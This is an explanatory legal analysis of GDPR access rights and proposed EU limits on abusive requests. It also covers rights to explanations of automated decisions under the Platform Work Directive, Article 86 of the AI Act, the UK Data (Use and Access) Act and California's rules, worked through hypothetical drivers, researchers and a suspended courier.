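The Commission's examples of abuse are reasonable. They include a person who tries to provoke a refusal to claim damages, one who only wants to harm the controller, and one who offers to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. But the general rule behind these examples is too broad, because it could also cover the many people who want their data for a legitimate purpose other than data protection, such as challenging a bill or writing a newspaper article.

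The Commission defended the lower burden of proof by arguing that abuse depends on the requester's conduct, which is mostly outside the controller's influence, so a controller may be able to prove abuse "only to a reasonable level". But courts often infer people's intentions from what they do, even though a controller can't know those intentions directly, and the CJEU has allowed controllers to rely on a requester's public record.

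The Commission's sentence on broad requests would have reversed existing practice. In the Irish case of the two planning applications, the controller broke the law by reading a general request too narrowly. Under that wording, the controller could have called the same request excessive. The proposed recital also stated that people should be "as specific as possible", much as the Amsterdam District Court told Uber's drivers.

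The governments' June draft is closer to the judgment, but it has its own list of examples:

- sending excessive numbers of identical or very similar requests solely to harm the controller
- offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit
- making a request "with the sole purpose of obtaining compensation" for a breach that the person deliberately provoked
- using a right with "the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure", or deliberately to burden public authorities

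The draft adds that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. However, its explanation of abuse covers requests under any GDPR right, and it would apply a matching definition of "excessive" to complaints to supervisory authorities. If a company refused someone's request as abusive, the regulator might then refuse their complaint on similar grounds.

The example about judicial procedures is the vaguest. It could cover a defendant who floods a court with requests to delay a trial. A company might also apply it to an opponent who uses a request to get evidence, although better evidence normally helps a court.

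### The October mandate and Parliament's timetable

The June draft was the result of five compromise texts in six months. The governments settled their position on 21 October, and the Council of the EU announced it that day in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections that Rudl describes concerned cookies.

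White's IAPP summary of the October mandate, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but not access requests. The June draft is therefore a good guide to the governments' approach to access, but their final wording may differ, since four months of talks followed the draft and Ireland took over from Cyprus as chair.

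The mandate does settle one point that affects access indirectly. The Commission wanted to amend the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else could. Under that definition, an advertising company that knows a user only as a number in a cookie could argue that it holds no personal data and that Article 15 doesn't apply, even if the user supplied the number.

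The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed this change in a joint opinion of 11 February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. The governments rejected the change from February onwards and kept the existing definition in October.

The Council's June draft also bears on whether a language model contains personal data. A recital states that such data may "in some instances be retained in the AI system or the AI model". This is closer to the EDPB's view that the answer depends on the case than to the Hamburg regulator's view that a model stores no personal data.

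Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and cannot start negotiating with the Council and the Commission until then. On the day of the *Brillen Rottler* judgment, the EU's heads of government had asked for a deal before the end of 2026. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft on 25 June that largely preserves safeguards on data subjects' rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Commission's version therefore has little visible support in the two institutions that must approve it, but it remains under consideration until they agree on something else.

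### A driver with a pay claim

Suppose a driver for a ride-hailing company believes it owes him holiday pay. He asks the company for all his data, including his trips, payments and the times he was logged in, and says he will use the data at an employment tribunal.

Under current law, he should get them. He wants to know what the company recorded, and he didn't take the job in order to send an access request. An Amsterdam court rejected Uber's argument that its drivers' requests were an abuse, and *Brillen Rottler* doesn't give the company a better argument.

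Under the Commission's wording, the company could refuse the request because a pay claim is not "the protection of their data". The driver could reply that he also wants to check whether the records are accurate, which is a data protection purpose. The recital does not cover requests made for both purposes. The company could also argue that a request for all data is overly broad, and it would only need to meet the lower standard of proof for abuse.

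The driver would have been better off not mentioning the tribunal. A rule that depends on people's purposes rewards those who hide them, and it would most affect those whose purposes are public. The drivers' union in the Uber cases had crowdfunded its legal action online, so Uber could easily have found evidence of what the data were for.

The June draft would largely restore his position, since pursuing a genuine wage claim is not an abusive intention. The company's best argument would be the clause on judicial procedures, but the company would have to show that he meant to damage the proceedings. That would be difficult if he only wanted accurate records of his hours. The same would be true under the October mandate if the governments kept the June wording.

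### A researcher who pools replies

Suppose a researcher asks 250 drivers to request their data with the same letter and share the replies, much as the Oxford study did. The letters are identical because the analysis needs the same fields from everyone, and broad because nobody outside the company knows which of its tables will matter.

These requests are lawful today. Each driver sends one request for their own data and seeks no advantage beyond the reply. Under the Commission's wording, the company could object to both the purpose and the breadth of the requests. The researcher might answer that the study checks whether the company makes unlawful automated decisions, which is a data protection question. That answer would be less convincing for a study of average hourly pay, although the method and the data would be the same.

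The June draft mentions "identical or largely similar requests", which describes the researcher's letters, but it treats such requests as abusive only if their sole aim is to harm the company. A company could still quote the slogans of a campaign group that helped organise the study as evidence of that aim. The word "sole" protects the researcher, because someone who wants to embarrass a company may also want to know how it sets pay.

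Researchers who test companies by opening accounts and then requesting the data are in a weaker position, even today. Like the newsletter subscriber, they deliberately create the conditions for a request, but they don't ask for money, and a complete reply is useful to them. Writing down their research plan before sending any requests would help them prove this later.

### Automated decisions

The Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22, on which the right to an explanation depends. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would allow automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of banning them with exceptions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

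The Austrian energy supplier could automate its refusals because it had too many applications to check by hand. Under the Commission's text, a supplier with ten applications a month could also call automation necessary, even though an employee could easily check them.

Such a change would not by itself remove the duty to explain, since a lawful automated decision still needs an explanation. It might make some companies more willing to admit that a decision was automated. Uber had a reason to insist that humans had closed its drivers' accounts, because a solely automated closure might have been illegal. Even with the change, Uber would still have had a reason to deny automation, because admitting it could have meant explaining the fraud model.

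The governments' first draft of February 2026 left out the new Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later version went further, stating in a recital that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* called the removal of the new Article 22 and other changes an important step but warned that other risks remained.

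### The case for limits

Controllers have reasonable complaints. A reply compiled by hand can cost them over a thousand dollars, and the requester pays nothing. A few people may also make requests in order to profit from a refusal, as the optician's dispute illustrates. Small firms are most exposed to this because they rarely have a lawyer or a procedure for requests, so they are more likely to make a mistake.

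The third complaint is that people use access requests to gain an advantage in lawsuits. Someone who has lost their job can ask for every e-mail that mentions them, then offer to drop the request as part of a settlement. The employer may pay to avoid weeks of searching, whether or not the claim has merit. Courts also have their own rules on which documents each side must produce, and an access request lets one side get around those rules. This argument is stronger in England, where both sides normally have to disclose relevant documents, than in Germany, where a party has far fewer ways to get the other side's records before a trial.

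There is little evidence on how common abusive requests are, and the studies of companies' replies give no sign of a flood of requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, with no separate estimate for narrowing the right of access.

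The *Brillen Rottler* judgment has also weakened the case for new legislation, because it lets controllers refuse serial claimants and makes it harder for those claimants to win damages. The remaining problem is honest requests that take a lot of work to answer. A rule about abuse is a poor way to deal with these, because it requires an employer to accuse a former employee of bad faith when the real problem is the number of e-mails.

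### The case against

Critics argue that controllers would use a wider exception against ordinary people. According to EDRi, companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests by alleging that they are abusive or excessive. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, opposes the restriction because it regards access as the central right of data subjects.

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, which Turki describes. They examined how four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or a successful claim, including those against Uber and Ola, might have ended under the Commission's proposal. They concluded that the companies would have had broader grounds for resisting requests. For example, a platform could have argued that drivers wanted evidence for an employment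 dispute. Workers might have needed to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or hire a lawyer to get information their employer already held.

This study is a legal thought experiment using selected cases that workers or regulators had won, so it can show what people might lose but not how many abusive requests the change would stop. It also tested the Commission's text, so much of its warning about access will no longer apply if the June wording on abusive intention becomes law.

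The study is convincing on one practical point, that the controller is the first to decide whether a request is abusive. An employer that wrongly refuses a request withholds the data until a regulator or a court intervenes, which took years in several of the cases described above. A lower standard of proof would matter even if no judge applied it, because many people will give up if a refusal sounds plausible.

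noyb complains in *AI* (2026) that the Commission fast-tracked the proposal without assessing its effect on fundamental rights or directly involving the EU's expert group on data protection. Most of noyb's criticism concerns a different clause, which would make it easier to use personal data for AI, but the complaint about procedure also applies to the clause on access. A proper assessment could have shown how many requests controllers receive, what share come from serial claimants and what happens to people whose requests they refuse. Without that information, both sides have to argue from individual cases.

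### Requests written with AI

Chatbots have made access requests easier to write and sometimes harder to answer. In *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (11 November 2026), the ICO, the British regulator, says that people increasingly use AI to write requests, but it gives no figures. It is therefore unclear whether AI has increased the number of requests or mainly changed their wording.

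The ICO recognises that AI can give people the confidence to make a request when they don't know what to ask for. It also lists typical problems with letters written with AI. They may be long, repetitive and broad, and may mix an access request with a complaint about service. Some cite foreign laws or court cases that don't exist.

None of this makes a request invalid. A controller must treat the request like any other, with the same deadline, as long as it is clear that the person wants their own data. The controller can ask the person what they mean, take longer if the request is complex, or consider whether the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

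Asking is usually the best of these options. Suppose a chatbot writes four pages demanding "all data, metadata, logs and algorithmic outputs" on behalf of someone who only wants to know why a shop refused to let her pay by invoice. The shop could save both sides a lot of work by asking her what she wants to know. Under the Commission's sentence on broad requests, it could have refused her instead. That would have been particularly harsh on people who use a chatbot because they don't know the right terms.

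AI creates a more serious risk when it invents contact details. A chatbot may add a false postal address to a letter, and a controller that uses it will send the person's file to a stranger. The ICO advises controllers to check the address against their records and to contact the person if in doubt. It gives similar advice about forged identity documents and letters of authority, which fraudsters can now produce with AI. James Pavur and Casey Knerr obtained confidential data through access requests in 2019 with far less technical help. Groups such as Worker Info Exchange, which send requests for many people, may therefore face more checks on whether each person authorised them.

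### The British limit on searches

Britain has limited how hard a controller must search rather than the reasons for which people may request their data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK version of Article 15 so that a person is entitled only to what the controller can find with "a reasonable and proportionate search". This limit applies to everyone, so a controller can rely on it without accusing anyone of abuse.

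This limit should do little harm to the driver with the pay claim. The company stores his trips and payments in databases under his driver number and can extract them in minutes. The limit is more likely to affect scattered material, such as old messages in which two managers discussed him. The researcher's 250 requests would mostly concern the same databases, and once the company had written a program to answer the first, the others would take little extra work. For data about algorithmic systems, a limit on effort is therefore much less damaging than a limit on purpose.

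Its two weaknesses are that the controller decides what is proportionate and that the requester can't see which systems the controller left out. The requester can reduce this problem by asking the controller to list the systems it searched and the search terms it used.

The other weakness is in how the value of information is judged. The ICO says AI-written requests often focus on information of limited value, and gives metadata (data about other data, such as when a record was created) as an example. Metadata can be important for checking an algorithmic system, even if it may add little to an e-mail about a parking space. The Oxford researchers could match Uber's fares to its payments only because both files contained timestamps, and the exact time of a refusal helped to show that a computer had rejected the Austrian energy customer. Someone who wants metadata about an automated decision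 should therefore explain what it would reveal, so that the controller can't dismiss the request as padding added by a chatbot.

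## Newer laws that give a right to an explanation

Under the GDPR, a company can often avoid explaining an algorithm by showing that an employee took a meaningful part in the decision. Two newer EU laws close this gap for some people. Britain and California also have new rules on automated decisions, but whether they apply still depends on how much a human took part in the decision.

| | EU Platform Work Directive | Article 86 of the EU AI Act | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | California's rules on automated decision-making technology |
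|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People who work through a digital platform in the EU, employed or not | People affected by certain high-risk AI systems | Anyone whose personal data feed the decision | California residents, including workers, if the business is large or trades heavily in data |
| Trigger | A decision that software takes or supports | A decision based on the system's output, with a significant effect that the person considers harmful | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | Technology that replaces human judgement on work, lending, housing, education or healthcare |
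| Does a human remove the right? | No | No | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Yes, if the human meets three conditions |
| What the organisation must disclose | Main parameters, their relative importance and the reasons for the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic involved | Purpose, logic and outcome, minus trade secrets |
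| To whom | Workers, their representatives and authorities | The affected person | The affected person | The person who asks |
| Deadline | Written reasons by the day a serious decision takes effect | None stated | One month for an access request | 45 days, extendable to 90 |
| Who enforces it | Data protection and labour authorities, courts | National AI authorities | The ICO, courts | California Privacy Protection Agency, attorney general |
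| Start | 2 December 2026, through national laws | 2 August 2026, though companies may dispute this | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### Platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Bolt, including those whose contract is with a subcontractor. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls the directive's provisions the EU's first duties of algorithmic transparency, but the GDPR already required companies to explain some algorithms. The new duties go much further than the GDPR's.

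The main difference is that the directive defines automated decision-making systems to include software used "to take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers. Uber would owe its drivers an explanation under the directive no matter how much its reviewers in Kraków had done, because its software had at least supported the decision. The definition also lists access to assignments and the pricing of individual assignments, which should help drivers get an explanation of matching and pay.

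Article 9 requires platforms to provide a general description of each system, including the main parameters, their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result. Platforms must give workers a concise version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Workers can also request a comprehensive version. Platforms must give job applicants a short description of the recruitment software before the process starts.

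Article 11 gives workers a right to a spoken or written explanation of individual decisions. The platform must also name a contact person with enough training and authority to discuss the facts. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for a job, the platform must send written reasons without waiting for a request, no later than the day the decision takes effect.

People need both a general description of the system and an explanation of the decision in their own case. Couriers might learn from a general description that missed deliveries count more towards a fraud score than detours do, but a courier who has lost her account also needs to know which deliveries the platform recorded as missed.

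A worker can ask the platform to review a decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks, with reasons that are "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The list of variables that the credit bureau KSV1870 sent would not meet that standard. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

The deadline for correcting a mistake can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. The platform has two weeks from the request to answer it, but only two weeks from the original decision to correct a mistake. If it suspends a courier on 7 December and she asks for a review on 14 December, it must correct any error by 21 December but has until 28 December to answer her. A cautious platform would therefore check serious decisions before anyone complains.

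### What the human has to do

Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This is stricter than the GDPR, which allows automated decisions under several exceptions.

Careful reviewers are needed because wrongful deactivations do not appear to be rare. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third of whom said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Almost half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relied on self-reports and is weak evidence about error rates in Europe.

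The directive does not define how much thought the human must give to the decision. It requires the staff who oversee automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to overrule them, and protects those staff from dismissal for doing so. A court could infer that someone who approves every flag without reading it has not taken a decision. The Dutch courts' test of human involvement supports that reading, but a platform could argue that the directive requires only a human decision-maker and that its manager was one.

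### Information for workers' representatives

The platform must give workers' representatives the comprehensive description of each system before it starts using the system and before it makes significant changes. They also receive the platform's assessment of the data protection risks. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate with them how automated and software-supported decisions affect workers, including whether it treats workers equally.

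This could reveal problems that don't appear in any individual file. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. One rider's records might show only that he had lost access to good shifts, while a comparison across riders could show what those who lost access had in common. But the platform performs the evaluation itself and could fail to measure bias, as DUO did in its yearly reviews of its own system.

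Representatives may bring in an expert of their choice if they need one to understand a planned system. The platform must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate. Representatives can also ask for average weekly hours and average income. These figures would help check findings like the Oxford study's on Uber drivers' pay, as long as it is clear whether the hours include waiting time.

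Representatives of self-employed workers have fewer rights. They can obtain the descriptions and the results of the evaluation, but only on data protection matters and only if national law provides for such representatives. They have no right to an expert at the platform's expense. This matters because platforms usually classify the people who work for them as self-employed.

The directive tries to reduce that problem by presuming that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Several of the drivers who sued Uber and Ola wanted their data to prove employment, which the presumption would now make easier.

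Pooling data should also become easier, because workers get a broader right to portability than under the GDPR. The right covers data generated through their work, including ratings, and they can have the platform send the data directly to someone else. A group like Worker Info Exchange could use it to collect files in a standard way, although platforms may still dispute which scores count as generated through the work.

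### Enforcement and exceptions

Data protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithms as far as they concern data protection, with fines of up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more. Unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest can go to court on workers' behalf. Judges must be able to order a platform to hand over evidence, including confidential information, with measures to protect that information. Articles 9 and 11 contain no exception for trade secrets.

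The rights to an explanation, written reasons and review do not apply to workers who are also "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries, meaning roughly people who sell to consumers through somebody else's website or app. That regulation has its own rules on giving reasons for a suspension. A freelance translator who finds clients on a platform may well be a business user. Uber drivers probably aren't, because in 2017 the CJEU treated Uber as a transport company rather than a mere intermediary. Still, a platform that insists its workers are independent businesses has an obvious reason to argue that they are business users. Even if that argument succeeded, the general description under Article 9 and the requirement for a human decision would still apply.

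### Which countries met the deadline

A directive needs national legislation to take full effect. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, listed them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, without Lithuania.

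The other countries are at different stages. Haász reports that about ten had finished consultations or published work plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus had laws on platform workers' employment status. France's labour minister had announced that the country would be late. Eight states, including Germany, had published no draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) notes that Germany's upper house had called for one before the deadline.

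On deadline day, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take late countries to the CJEU, which last year fined Germany €34 million for implementing a whistle-blower directive late. But this does little for a courier in Berlin today, because under settled EU law an individual can't rely directly on a directive against a private company. A German court must read existing German law in line with the directive as far as it can, but it can't create a right to written reasons that the legislature has not enacted.

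The new duties have been binding for only a few days, even in countries whose governments met the deadline. There is no evidence yet of what platforms write in their statements of reasons, or whether workers can use those statements.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to take a decision about them. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, recruiting staff, and monitoring or dismissing workers. Critical infrastructure is the only Annex III category it excludes.

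The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, as under the GDPR, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must have taken the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system, but it does not have to be solely automated. Article 86 could therefore give Leila an explanation even if a loan officer had weighed her score against other things before refusing her.

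The required explanation is fairly modest. The bank would have to tell Leila what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention weights or counterfactuals, and it sets no deadline. The duty falls on the bank as the system's user, and the bank may not know how a credit bureau's model works. To find that out, Leila would have to rely on the SCHUFA judgment and send the bureau an access request.

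The right also applies only if the software meets the Act's definition of AI. Under that definition, a system must infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law). The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so Article 86 would probably not have helped the students whom DUO scored with its points formula.

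Under its third paragraph, Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone entitled to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR must therefore use the GDPR. Article 86 matters mainly when a human took a real part in the decision and no special law, such as the Platform Work Directive, covers the decision. The Act allows countries to adopt rules that protect workers better.

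### When Article 86 starts

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended start dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not change the dates of other obligations.

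A company could still argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 until December 2027, because the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is itself in Section 1 and so no system is legally high-risk before then.

The better reading is that the right already applies, because lawmakers listed the provisions they were postponing and did not include Article 86. The European Union explained in the preamble to the amending regulation that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but a bank does not need a technical standard to tell a customer why it refused her. The company's argument is still plausible, and a court will have to decide.

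It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies to older systems. The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market when their rules start, which lasts until the design changes significantly. The provision refers to "operators", a term that includes organisations that only use a system. If the grace period covers Article 86, a bank that kept an old model unchanged could avoid explaining it for years.

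People may also not know that they can ask for an explanation. The Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, but that duty is in Section 3 and has been postponed to December 2027. Until then, someone may have a right to an explanation without being told that AI was involved. No known court ruling has settled any of these questions.

### Britain's new rules

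The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles generally allow solely automated decisions that have significant effects, but set tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

In return, the controller must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act doesn't specify what this information must contain or set a deadline for providing it. An access request remains the clearer way to find out the logic involved. British courts may take account of the CJEU's judgment in CK's credit-score case but don't have to follow it.

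All of this applies only if there was no "meaningful human involvement". The Act writes the regulators' earlier reading of "solely" into law and requires controllers to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. That should make it harder for a controller to argue that an employee who merely confirms a score is meaningfully involved. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a government could loosen the test without passing another Act.

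The new articles have applied since February 2026. There are not yet enough court decisions to show whether people receive better information than before.

### California's new rules

California's privacy regulator wrote its rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the law that van Kempen and colleagues used to test data brokers. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, so there can be no evidence yet of how that part works in practice.

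An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a human decide. The final version covers only technology that replaces human decision-making, or that a business uses without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is the most precise definition in the four laws, and a business can check its own procedure against it.

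The business must notify people before it uses the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Afterwards, a person can ask why the business used the technology, how it processed their data to produce a result, and what the outcome was. The answer may include the parameters behind the result.

California lets a business withhold trade secrets and information that would weaken its ability to resist fraud. Unlike the CJEU, it does not require the business to show the disputed material to an authority or court. The business can decide for itself what is secret, and an unhappy requester can complain to the regulator or the attorney general but generally can't sue.

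### A suspended courier under each law

Suppose a courier called Sofia delivers meals to a tower block where her phone often loses its signal. The delivery company's software detects that she marked six orders as delivered while her phone seemed to be elsewhere, and flags her for fraud. A manager sees the words "high risk", clicks "confirm" after four seconds and suspends her account.

The table compares her position with what it would have been if the manager had examined the six deliveries, called her and then decided. It assumes that she is not a business user and that the fraud model counts as AI.

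| Where Sofia works | The manager only clicks | The manager investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Explanation, written reasons the same day, review within two weeks | The same |
| Germany | Explanation under the GDPR, if she sends an access request | Explanation under Article 86, if it already applies |
| Britain | Information about the decision, human review, logic on request | Her data, but no right to the logic |
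| California, from January 2027 | Outcome and logic, except trade secrets and anti-fraud information | Her data, but no right to the logic |

Sofia does best in Estonia. The company must tell her the reasons on the day of the suspension, so she can point out the problem with the signal at once. The company can't avoid this duty by exaggerating the manager's role. She could also argue that the suspension was unlawful because a four-second click was not a human decision, but she gets her explanation either way.

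In Germany she has to work out which law applies. If the click was meaningless, the GDPR entitles her to an explanation within a month, and Article 86 doesn't apply. If the company proves that the manager really investigated, her GDPR claim fails and she can turn to Article 86. The company might then reply that Article 86 doesn't apply either, because the Platform Work Directive already provides this right under EU law. It would be perverse to deny her an explanation because Germany was late in implementing the directive, but the wording allows the company to make that argument.

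In Britain, the outcome depends on what the manager did in those four seconds. Sofia should win, because nobody can examine six deliveries in that time. But she would first have to learn how long the manager took, and the company, which holds that record, may describe its procedure only as "human review".

California's definition makes this point easier to establish, since a manager who looked only at a label did not analyse any other information. Sofia could still receive the least useful answer, in which the company confirms that software flagged her for suspected fraud but withholds the delivery pattern that triggered the flag, because other couriers could use it to avoid detection. She would know that a machine had made the decision, but not that the six deliveries to the tower block were the reason.

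In Britain and California, Sofia should therefore also ask for the ordinary copy of her data, including the times of the flag and the manager's click, and the location records for her recent deliveries. The times could help prove that there was no meaningful human review. The location records might help her find the missing signal even if the company never explains its model.
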